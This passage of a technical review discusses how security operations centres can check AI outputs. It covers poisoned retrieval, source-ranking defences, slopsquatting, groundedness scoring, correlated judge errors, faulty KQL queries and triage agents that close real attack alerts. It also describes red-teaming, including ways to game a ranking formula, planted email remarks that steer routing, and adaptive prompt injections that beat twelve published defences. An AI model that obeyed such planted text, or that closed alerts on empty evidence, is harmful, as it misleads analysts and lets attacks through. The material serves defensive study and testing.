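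An analyst then asks about the domain. The blog post ranks first by similarity, with a score of 0.84, and the model answers that the domain is benign. The post's AuthRank is only 0.05. When the software reorders the passages, a legitimate document with a similarity of 0.68 and an AuthRank of 0.21 moves to the top. The model now answers "unknown" because it has no reliable information about the domain. This answer is correct, but it protects the SOC only if the software treats it as a reason to keep the alert open.

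In another test, the researchers asked five questions about well-known hacking groups and planted ten poisoned passages for each. The model answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only poisoned passages, all with low scores, and declined to answer. On a poisoned version of the MS MARCO questions, AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. It did not use dates or authors in this test because the data include neither.

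### How an attacker could raise the score

This idea is promising but has very little evidence behind it so far. The test used a threat-intelligence collection of about 300 excerpts and only five questions, which are too few to establish a success rate. The hacking groups are also famous enough that the model may have already known the answers. In two of the four correct answers, the most authoritative source was Wikipedia, one of the places where attackers are likely to plant text, according to *DenialRAG*.

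The tests also assumed an attacker who doesn't know about AuthRank. An attacker who did know might try to exploit its formula. In the example with four documents, suppose the attacker publishes five follow-up posts that link only to X. Each of the nine documents then starts with 0.15 / 9, or about 0.017. X rises to about 0.088, while A falls to 0.045 even before any reduction for age. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this kind of attack. They also noticed that their software sometimes linked genuine documents to malicious ones, largely because the malicious ones also contained true statements.

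*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) tested attacks on other systems that store knowledge as a graph. It planted text that corrupts the relations these systems extract from documents, with success rates of up to 98% on several kinds of data, including cybersecurity data. AuthRank uses its graph differently, so the figure doesn't apply to it directly, but Jia and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect attacks on their own graph. As defenses, they suggest starting from a small group of verified authors or requiring several authors to agree.

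A more basic problem is that a genuine first report by an unknown author gets a low score for the same reason the attacker's post does. Author credibility doesn't help a newcomer. The first public account of a new attack is often the most valuable, and it doesn't always come from a well-known company. Jia and colleagues didn't measure how many honest reports their method would suppress.

### Checks on identity and checks on truth

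An allowlist is simpler than a score. The SOC decides which sources it trusts, and the software ignores the rest. Park and colleagues think restricting an agent to established sources is often the strongest practical defence, but they also see a drawback. Established sources are enough for Log4Shell, but they may not yet cover a vulnerability announced this morning.

A provenance record applies the same principle to individual documents. The closest test of one is in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis about UK building regulations. A register listed each official document with its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. With no defence, planting five false passages per question corrupted 33 of 150 answers. The most useful of the three defences tested was a filter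 that excluded passages that came from unregistered documents. In its main configuration, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean data.

The filter does not check whether a passage is true. It treats a forged amendment to the regulations the same as a genuine one that nobody has registered yet. A SOC would face this problem every time a software company updates a security advisory.

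The system in the thesis, LightRAG, answers from both passages and a graph of facts that it extracts from the documents. The descriptions in the graph do not record which document they came from. The thesis also found that when a genuine amendment was left off the register, its wording still reached the model through the graph for 14 of 16 questions. Poisoned text reached the model in the same way. A provenance check therefore has to happen before software indexes a document, or trace every summary and extracted fact back to its source.

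A digital signature shows that an advisory was signed with the publisher's key, but not that its content is true. An attacker who steals the key can sign a false advisory.

Intelligence services have long graded a source separately from the information it provides. Under the Admiralty code, an analyst gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its information. This lets the analyst record that a usually reliable source has said something improbable. F and 6 mean the analyst can't judge, which would be the right grade for an unknown blogger's post about a domain registered last week.

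Checking a report against independent sources comes closest to testing whether it is true. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, by Janku, Xiao and Caris, presents VeraCTI, which combines this check with a ranking of sources. The tool extracts a report's main claims and technical details, searches the web for related articles, looks up addresses and file fingerprints in databases such as VirusTotal, and calculates the probability that the report is misleading. It had an F1 of 0.88 on 150 genuine, generated and mixed reports. It did very well on complete fabrications but only moderately well on genuine reports with false parts, which a careful attacker would probably write.

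VeraCTI also raises a flag if a report calls an address malicious and the databases don't recognise it. Early in a campaign, this check could flag a true warning about a new domain, because nobody else has reported the domain yet. The attacker's blog post could also look accurate when it says that VirusTotal shows no detections, since that is probably true of a domain that hasn't attacked anyone.

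| Check | What it tests | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Identity: the document comes from a source the SOC approved | An approved source that is mistaken or that an attacker has taken over |
| Hash in a register | Identity: the file hasn't changed since the SOC registered it | A false document that somebody registered |
| Digital signature | Identity: the holder of the publisher's key issued it | The publisher's own errors; a stolen key |
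| AuthRank | Reputation: other documents build on it, or its author's earlier work scored well | A group of false documents that support each other |
| Admiralty grade | An analyst's opinion of the source and, separately, of the information | An analyst's misjudgement |
| Independent corroboration | Truth: evidence from elsewhere agrees | Sources that copy each other; databases with no record yet |

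The best corroboration for a document is evidence its author couldn't have written or influenced. For a new domain, this may be the SOC's own observation of what a program does after contacting the domain. Neither a vendor's signature on a report nor a perfect record of where a blog post came from can replace that observation.

### Whether people can spot generated reports

If these checks fail, the last safeguard is an analyst noticing something odd about a fake report. Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) tested this in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* They trained TinyLlama, a language model small enough to run on a home computer, on real threat reports. They then mixed 50 of its most realistic sentences with 50 by human authors and asked 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals to tell them apart.

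The average score was 49.95%, the same as guessing. The professionals scored between 47% and 57%, and only one participant, a student, scored above 60%. People recognised 57% of the human sentences but only 43% of the generated ones, so they more often mistook generated sentences for human ones than the reverse. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025) reached a similar result with a different generator, and found that a background in computer science made no difference.

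Some software did better on the same 100 sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 87% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 85%, but GPT-4o only 52%. A detector the researchers built for the purpose caught all 50 generated sentences but also flagged 32% of the human-written ones.

These scores measure whether people and programs can tell who wrote a text, not whether the text is true. An honest analyst may draft a report with a language model, and an attacker can write a lie by hand. Single sentences are also harder to judge than whole reports, which an analyst can compare with other evidence. An older study, with only ten participants, tested whether professional threat hunters could tell if reports were true. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) says they were as likely to accept fake reports as authentic ones and labelled most of the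 fakes true.

*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) studied disinformation more generally, and asked people both whether a text was machine-generated and whether it was true. They recognised 58.6% of false generated texts as machine-generated, but only 44.6% of truthful ones. They were better at judging truth, with 75.1% correct for the false texts and 65.8% for the truthful ones. The 44.6% figure matters because an attacker could use truthful generated texts to build a reputation. A blog might publish accurate generated reports for a year before its first lie, and by then AuthRank's author-credibility score would help the attacker.

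## Experiments on checking answers, verdicts and queries

Even when nobody is attacking them or tampering with their sources, language models still invent names, attach real facts to the wrong incident, write queries that search the wrong column and close alerts about real attacks. How well a SOC can catch such mistakes depends on what it can compare the output with. Identifiers are the easiest to check, because a registry either lists a name or doesn't. Cited claims, database queries and verdicts on alerts take more work. Proposed responses are the hardest to check, because written policy covers only part of what makes a response right.

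### Looking up package names

Analysts often ask models for commands and scripts, and a script may begin by installing packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who works out which names models invent can publish malware under those names. This attack is called slopsquatting.

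Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models invent names. The study collected 199,840 answers to programming questions in April 2026 and checked them against the live registries in November:

1. Software extracts the package names from install commands and import statements.
2. It looks up each name through two separate services per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counts as absent only if all four lookups agree.
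3. If the package exists, the software compares its creation date with the date of the answer, because a package created later was still an invention at the time.

The five models each invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package names, and 104 of the invented names came from all five. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the newer study, invented 4.8%.

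Lookups can also give wrong results. These rates are about a fifth lower than in earlier versions of Churilov's study, which used old package lists and counted some correct names as invented. For example, a Python program imports `skimage`, but the package that provides it is called `scikit-image`.

A package name can also exist and still be the wrong one. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 package names from locally run coding models as probable inventions. About half of them existed on PyPI, as lookalikes or low-quality packages with plausible names, so a simple lookup would have passed them. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. A SOC would be safer checking names against its own list of approved packages,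 although it would then reject some good ones.

### Real vulnerabilities, wrong incident

Vulnerability numbers are just as easy to look up, because public databases list the CVE numbers given to publicly known flaws. A lookup will catch an invented number, but models rarely invent them in threat intelligence work.

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) gave 315 real threat reports to two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and had them list the attacker groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques in the campaign that each report described. The models found 81–99% of the correct answers (recall), but only 3–34% of the items they listed were correct (precision). GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 vulnerability numbers per report, while the reference answers had at most two. GPT-6.1-Sol, a more expensive model, did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of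 about 6%.

To find out what had gone wrong, Qian had two other models label a sample of 360 extracted items. After weighting to represent the full set, 65.6% were background mentions, such as a flaw from an older attack that the report cites for comparison. Another 19.9% belonged to the incident but weren't in the reference answers, which list only the main items, so the precision scores are somewhat too low. About 10% were correct, and only 1.2% had no support in the report. More than 99% of the wrong vulnerability numbers appeared somewhere in the text, so a database lookup would have passed nearly all of them.

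Older figures are much higher, but they came from easier tests. According to Qian, papers had claimed 83–97% precision until *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) traced those results to inputs of 18 to 106 words. On full-length reports, that study found recall below 80%. It also found 67–72% precision on vulnerabilities, but its scoring rules differed from Qian's, so Qian's 6% doesn't mean that models have got worse.

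The models' reported confidence did not help in finding the errors. It averaged 80–90% or more, although only 5–32% of the items counted as correct. Their calibration error was between 0.53 and 0.94, where 0 is perfect.

### Testing claims against their sources

When an answer rests on retrieved documents, software can test whether those documents support it. The usual measure is groundedness:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that somebody could check separately. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a test of answers about city neighbourhoods, gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which contains three claims.
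2. A judge, usually another model, compares each claim with the retrieved passages and decides whether they support it.
3. Software divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

Suppose a company runs version 4.2 of a file-transfer program, and an analyst asks whether it needs an urgent patch. The security system retrieves the vendor's advisory, and the model's answer contains four claims: the flaw affects versions 4.0 and 4.1, version 4.2 is safe, the vendor knows of no attacks, and the company can wait for next month's update. The advisory supports the first three claims but doesn't mention waiting, so the groundedness is 3 / 4 = 0.75. Without the advice about waiting, the score would be 3 / 3 = 1.

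Now suppose the vendor corrected its advisory on Wednesday, because version 4.2 is vulnerable after all and attackers are already exploiting it. Two of the three remaining claims are false, but the score is still 1 because the software retrieved Monday's version. As with the false blog post in the earlier example, a fully grounded answer can be wrong because its source is wrong.

Judging a claim's source separately from its correctness, as the neighbourhood benchmark does, shows this difference. The benchmark checks claims from outside the supplied document against real-world facts where possible. But when the document conflicts with those facts, the benchmark follows the document, so it would also accept Monday's advisory.

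An answer can also get a perfect score by saying very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that scoring only the share of claims that are supported rewards such answers, and that the ranking of models changed when the score also measured how many of the relevant facts an answer included. A summary of alerts can have a groundedness of 1 even if it leaves out the one log entry that shows the attack.

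The judge also makes mistakes. The judge in *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, compares each claim with one passage at a time, so it rejects correct claims that need two passages to support them. For example, if one document says that a server runs version 4.1 and another says that version 4.1 is vulnerable, neither alone supports the claim that the server is vulnerable.

*Deepchecks* (2026) compared several scorers by the chance that each scores a grounded answer higher than an ungrounded one, which would be 50% for guessing. RAGAS, a popular scorer, reached 65% on one collection of test sets and 80–83% on two others. Deepchecks' own product reached 84–92%, but the vendor ran this comparison itself, and none of the test sets was about security.

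A stricter check is to require the exact sentence behind each claim. Qian tested whether the evidence models gave for their extractions contained the extracted item. At the strictest setting, it did for only 24–40% of extractions, but much of the shortfall came from differences in wording. For example, a model might correctly output the standard technique name "Spearphishing Link" where the report describes a malicious hyperlink in an email attachment. A SOC that rejected every claim without a word-for-word match would discard many correct ones.

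### Asking again, or asking another model

If there is no source to check an answer against, software can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes the idea behind SelfCheckGPT, an early version of this check. Facts the model has learned should recur across the answers, while invented ones should change each time.

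Comparing repeated runs works to the extent that their errors are independent. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and each run errs independently, three runs will all be wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If every run makes the same mistakes, all three will be wrong 20% of the time, and the analyst learns nothing from their agreement.

Models repeat some mistakes consistently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that in small models more than 68% of one class of errors persisted through ten repeated runs. Among high-confidence answers, agreement between runs separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing (0.52 and 0.54 for two models, where 0.5 is chance). *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) concludes that measuring a model's uncertainty can't find these errors, and that somebody has to check the answer against outside facts.

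In Qian's threat intelligence experiments, the software ran each extraction five times and ranked the items by how often they appeared. For one model, 50% of the attacker groups in the top 30% of the ranking were correct, compared with 32% of all the groups it extracted. The ranking is useful to a SOC that can review only part of the output, although half of the top-ranked groups were still wrong.

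Qian then added one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence attributed a different vulnerability to the attack, the two models accepted it in 96% and 100% of cases. When the sentence mentioned a fake vulnerability explicitly described as unrelated to the attack, one model still linked it to the attack in 27% of cases and the other in 4.5%. The fake vulnerabilities appeared in about 89% of the repeated runs, so their frequency did not help identify them as errors. All five runs used the same report, so agreement between them shows only that the model interpreted the report the same way each time.

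A second model as judge has the same weakness if it shares the first model's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters. They had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers to general questions. Then they calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

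n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5.

Better models still tended to make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

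It isn't clear how much a SOC gains by choosing a judge from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about as many between companies as within one. A different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for making such decisions. None of these tests used security questions, so the exact correlations may differ in a SOC, but the results make it unwise to treat agreement among three models as three independent judgments.

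### Running queries and detection rules

Queries and detection rules are easier to check than prose because software can run them on data with known answers. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) explains that a detection rule is a standing query, so the same tests suit both.

Many systems check only whether a query runs. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) shows that queries can pass this check and still be wrong. In the study, a small model translated 230 questions into KQL, the query language of Microsoft's security products, and a larger model corrected the drafts. Of the resulting queries, 98.7% had valid syntax and 90.6% used only columns that exist. But when compared with queries written by people, they scored only 0.66 out of 1 for choosing the right tables, 0.54 for filtering on the right columns and 0.56 for filtering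 on the right values. These last three scores slightly understate the queries' accuracy, because a correct query loses points if it differs from the human-written one.

Letting the model retry failed queries doesn't fix queries that run but return wrong results. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested an agent on 96 questions about a crime database. Whenever a query failed, the agent got the error and tried again, and it repaired all 160 failures. Four to six questions per run still got wrong results because their queries ran without an error.

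In a SOC, the most dangerous result is an empty one. Suppose an analyst asks which devices have tried to reach an attacker's server at 203.0.113.50 in the last week. Microsoft's table of network events has a column LocalIP for the device's own address and a column RemoteIP for the address at the other end. The model writes:

```
DeviceNetworkEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(7d)
| where ActionType == "ConnectionSuccess"
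| where LocalIP == "203.0.113.50"
| project Timestamp, DeviceName
```

The syntax is valid, the table and columns exist, and the query runs without an error. It returns no rows, because no device in the company has the attacker's address as its own. The analyst may well conclude that no device tried to reach the server.

Three invented records from the past week are enough to expose the mistake:

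| Device | LocalIP | RemoteIP | ActionType | Should match | Generated query | With RemoteIP instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop-17 | 10.0.4.17 | 203.0.113.50 | ConnectionSuccess | Yes | No | Yes |
| laptop-31 | 10.0.4.31 | 203.0.113.50 | ConnectionFailed | Yes | No | No |
| laptop-22 | 10.0.4.22 | 198.51.100.7 | ConnectionSuccess | No | No | No |

The generated query finds neither of the two devices. Replacing LocalIP with RemoteIP finds laptop-17 but still misses the device in the second record, because the query counts only successful connections. The analyst asked about attempts, and a laptop whose connection failed may still have malware on it. With that condition also removed, the query gives the right answer for all three records.

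Connections to an address are easy to confuse with connections from it. Muzammil and colleagues introduce KQL by asking which devices connected *to* an address, but their query filters on LocalIP, and its caption describes connections *from* that address.

Poor test data would have hidden both errors. If tested only on harmless records, like the one for laptop-22, the generated query would look perfect because it never raises a false alarm. It would also pass on a record made to fit the query, with the attacker's address under LocalIP. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) includes a test of this second kind, built from each rule's own keywords, and warns that a perfect score shows only that the test software works.

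*RuleAutoPilot* (2026), which writes rules for the network monitor Suricata, applies three tests in order. The rule must load, fire on a recording of the malware's traffic, and not fire on harmless traffic. The second test catches rules like the query above. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) found that three other systems based on language models wrote rules for most attacks, but many of the rules never fired because they looked for the wrong text or in the wrong field. Having a second model review the rule doesn't replace this test. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) describes a system with such a reviewer, which improves the quality of the rules but isn't designed to catch invented details.

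The most realistic test data come from staged attacks. For *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) attacked Linux machines, container clusters and Microsoft's Azure cloud in an isolated environment and recorded the logs. An agent reads a threat report, explores the logs and writes a rule and a query. Software then runs the query and compares every returned row with the known traces of the attack. The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. About a third of the score rewards intermediate steps such as finding the right report, so the score isn't a detection rate. The average score across all the models was 0.585 on Linux but only 0.282 in the cloud, where a rule had to connect events from several logs. Newer models probably do better, and a SOC can run the same kind of test on them.

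A good result applies only to the attacks in the recording. A query that finds one staged attack may miss the same attack if the attacker changes a file name, so the test set needs several variants of each attack.

### Comparing verdicts with known cases

A SOC can test a model's verdicts by giving the model old alerts and comparing its answers with what analysts eventually concluded. Published experiments do the same with recorded attacks, and their results depend heavily on how much evidence the model receives.

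*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models an alert together with the network traffic behind it. On one set of 100 alerts, half of them false, GPT-5 was right 98% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96%. These scores don't measure the work of finding the relevant evidence, which someone has to do first in real triage.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how much a structured search for evidence helps. Their alert said only "Suspicious behaviour". A fixed query first produced an overview of the network alerts around that time. The workflow then had these steps:

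1. A model chose up to four prepared queries and some search words, and could add one query of its own.
2. Ordinary software checked and ran the searches.
3. A second call to the model summarised the results.
4. A third call gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round.

For comparison, the model alone received only the alert and the overview. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model, on half an hour of logs from an attack and on half an hour of harmless logs from the same server.

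| Model | Alone, attack logs: malicious / benign / uncertain | Workflow, attack logs: malicious | Workflow, harmless logs: benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% / 0% / 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% / 35% / 65% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% / 1% / 99% | 94% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% / 100% / 0% | 81% | 52% |

The models alone never recognised the attack. The paper's text states that they called it benign, but its figures show that most of the answers were "uncertain", which is a reasonable response to so little evidence. The comparison therefore mainly measures the benefit of looking at the logs. With the workflow, only 2 of 400 runs on harmless logs ended with the verdict "malicious", but GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time and so would have saved the analysts no work on false alarms.

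The percentages are also little evidence that a model would recognise other attacks. All the runs on attack logs used the same attack, which left 286 failed logins for one user, and the researchers invented the alert. A hundred runs on one case show only that a model is consistent. The researchers describe the workflow as a proof of concept.

A larger benchmark gave much worse results. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of logs from a simulated company network through a real SIEM and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, including taking a majority vote over several investigations, having the model review its own decision, and having it write and then answer a list of checking questions. The five approaches missed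 between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

The reason, according to the investigation records, is that agents often searched for activity around an alert, found nothing and took this as a sign that the alert was harmless. When the searches came back empty, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. As with the query above, an empty result may only mean that the search was wrong.

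Both forms of self-checking introduced more errors than they corrected. The self-review corrected 16 errors but introduced 79 new ones, and the checking questions corrected 25 but introduced 132. In both cases, the model mostly reinterpreted the evidence it already had instead of looking for more.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, and another runs the searches. A third, working in a separate context, challenges the verdict if the evidence contradicts it or is incomplete. A judge then either decides or orders another round of searches. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other approaches. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and did not make any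 correct ones wrong.

So a separate reviewer can work when it can require new evidence, even if it runs on the same model. But the 3.1% may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. Attacks were also unusually easy to separate from harmless activity, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that never fired on harmless activity in this sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. The agents did not have this information, but a SOC whose rules separate attacks from harmless activity less cleanly should expect a lower score.

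In a test without planted text, Canale also found that models close too many alerts. Using a model as a filter reduced false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3. But the filter closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack, and the share of attacks that reached an analyst fell from 53% to 30–37%.

A SOC that tests a model on cases its analysts have resolved needs to remove their notes first, because the notes may reveal the answer. The old verdicts are also sometimes wrong. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert, a model that makes the same mistake will be marked correct.

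### Comparing plans with written policy

Software can at least check whether a proposed response follows the organisation's rules. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SOCpilot* on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to draft a response plan for each incident from five permitted actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an address, and restore a machine. The models couldn't carry out the actions.

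A program with fixed rules then checked each plan. It can add mandatory steps and prerequisites, and remove actions that lack the required approval. If a plan consists only of restoring a machine, for example, the program first adds a step to collect evidence, which restoring could destroy. It then removes the restoration because nobody has approved it. The program corrects the plan before an analyst reads it, unlike a policy engine that blocks tool calls.

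The researchers drafted every plan twice, with and without the policy in the model's instructions. The share of plans that broke a rule was:

| Model | Without policy text | With policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text helped one model slightly and made the other far worse. The rules may have done this harm by naming the restricted actions and so bringing them to the model's attention. A SOC can't assume that a model will follow a policy just because the policy is in its prompt.

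The checking program removed 466 unapproved actions from the 800 plans, 431 of them restorations and 35 isolations. The corrected plans broke almost no rules. This is unsurprising because the program applied the same rules that were used to score the plans. The incidents also tested only the rules about approval. No incident triggered the rule that makes containment mandatory, and no plan broke the rule that requires evidence before restoration.

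Analysts' own responses to the same 200 incidents broke no rules, but that result rests partly on an assumption. The researchers had no logs of actual approvals, so they inferred approval from the type of task the analyst had recorded.

A plan can follow the rules and still not be a good one. Across the 800 plans, the models left out 515 administrator password resets that the analysts had performed. No rule required a reset, so the program didn't add any.

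## Tests of whole systems against attackers who adapt

Most of the experiments so far tested one check at a time, often with attacks written before the check existed. A SOC also needs to know what gets through when all its checks run together and the attacker can learn from each failure. Security teams test this by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission. Determined red teams have broken most of the defences they attacked, including many that had stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set.

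### Designing the test

Checks that work well separately can still fail together. In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers describes an assistant that routed incoming emails by rules such as "send invoices to Finance". Researchers at Blue41, his security company, added a remark to an email that looked like ordinary information about it. The remark contained nothing for a detector to flag, but the assistant relied on it when choosing a rule, so the sender decided where the email went. Testing the detector alone could not have revealed the problem, because the remark did harm only when combined with the routing rules.

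For the triage agent in the running example, a test might go like this:

1. Write down what the attacker controls (the user-agent field, the requested web address and a blog) and what the attacker can see.
2. Define success as a harmful result, such as the SIEM closing, muting or downgrading the alert for a real attack.
3. Run a fixed set of old attacks and harmless alerts, and keep it for testing later versions.
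4. Give a human or automated attacker a set number of tries, with feedback after each one.
5. Repeat every trial, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.
6. Test again after any change to the model, the prompt or the data sources.

An outsider who writes to a server's log doesn't normally learn what the triage agent concluded, but could buy the product and practise on a private copy. The test of *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence for agents, allowed for this by giving the attacker a description of the defence, information about which tool calls it had blocked, and 200 tries per case. A SOC that does the same will probably overestimate its risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

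Testers should use the system's own records, here the status of the alert in the SIEM, to determine whether the harmful result occurred. If the detector misses a planted note but the policy engine keeps the alert open, the attack has failed. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar approach for an email assistant, where an attack succeeds only if the planted text extracts sensitive information from conversations that the attacker has never seen.

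A model may refuse an order to delete files because deleting files looks dangerous, even if it would have followed a milder order from the same source. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) therefore used harmless goals, such as getting an assistant that was booking a tutoring session to record somebody's blood pressure. This approach suits a SOC because closing an alert is routine for a triage agent and doesn't look suspicious.

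The fixed set shows whether a new version has brought back an old weakness. It can start from published collections such as LogJack and grow with every attack that succeeds. Google has specialist teams attack its office software and keeps a catalogue of the new methods they find. The harmless alerts are needed because without them an agent that escalated everything would get a perfect score.

Newer models aren't always better at resisting attacks. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI noticed that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted them. A new data source can also change a system's test results, because it gives attackers another way in. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into a chat better than those that arrived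 through tools and outside content.

Attacks spread over several turns of a conversation need a separate test. Cisco found that they succeeded up to 92% of the time against eight open models, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*. Cisco's Amy Chang recommends tracking resistance to these attacks as a separate figure.

### What open tools automate

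Three free tools automate much of the repetitive work. Nvidia's garak sends a model batches of prepared prompts and runs small programs over the answers to count failures. Microsoft's PyRIT is a Python toolkit that lets programmers have one model attack another over several turns and a third score the answers. promptfoo generates attacks from a description of an application and can rerun them whenever the developers change the application.

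The results depend heavily on which attacks the tester selects. AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, records that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b resisted 253 of 256 prompts in promptinject, one of garak's modules. Plushcap's *GPT-5.2 initial trust and safety assessment* summarises a promptfoo test of GPT-5.2 that took about 30 minutes. Plain requests for forbidden content succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% for more advanced single-turn attacks and 78.5% for multi-turn ones. The promptfoo attacks were jailbreaks rather than instructions planted in documents, so these rates are weak evidence of how the model would handle a log containing such instructions.

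The tester still has to connect the tool to the complete system, find out which log fields outsiders can write to, and send the attacks through the real log collector. The tester must also write the check for a harmful result, because a tool that looks for a particular phrase in the answer won't detect that the SIEM has closed the wrong alert.

A system may also pass a test only because the attack tool is weak. Kurakin and colleagues ran Prompt Siren, which they describe as the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's extra protections switched on. It succeeded in 2 scenarios, while a version of their own attacker succeeded in 6 with only 25 tries per scenario. Most researchers don't publish their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse, so a SOC may have to build one or hire people who can.

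### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did more than any other study to discredit fixed tests. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had shown attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
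|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training the model to resist | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96–100% |
| Detectors | ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | DataSentinel | Over 80% |

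The DataSentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The tests used different benchmarks, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and adaptive ones 96%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against every kind of defence tested.

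The attackers had generous but not enormous budgets. One automated method, which trained the attacking model on its own results, got 160 tries at each target, in 32 sessions of five. The team also held a contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%, though this compares one program with the combined efforts of many people.

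Nasr and colleagues had to check the successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving its goal, for instance by repeating a phrase until the model echoes it. They also found that models used as judges are unreliable.

Nasr and colleagues used models from 2025 and didn't include designs such as CaMeL. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A SOC therefore can't use the success rates to estimate how long a defence would delay an intruder. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

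### How long nine configurations lasted

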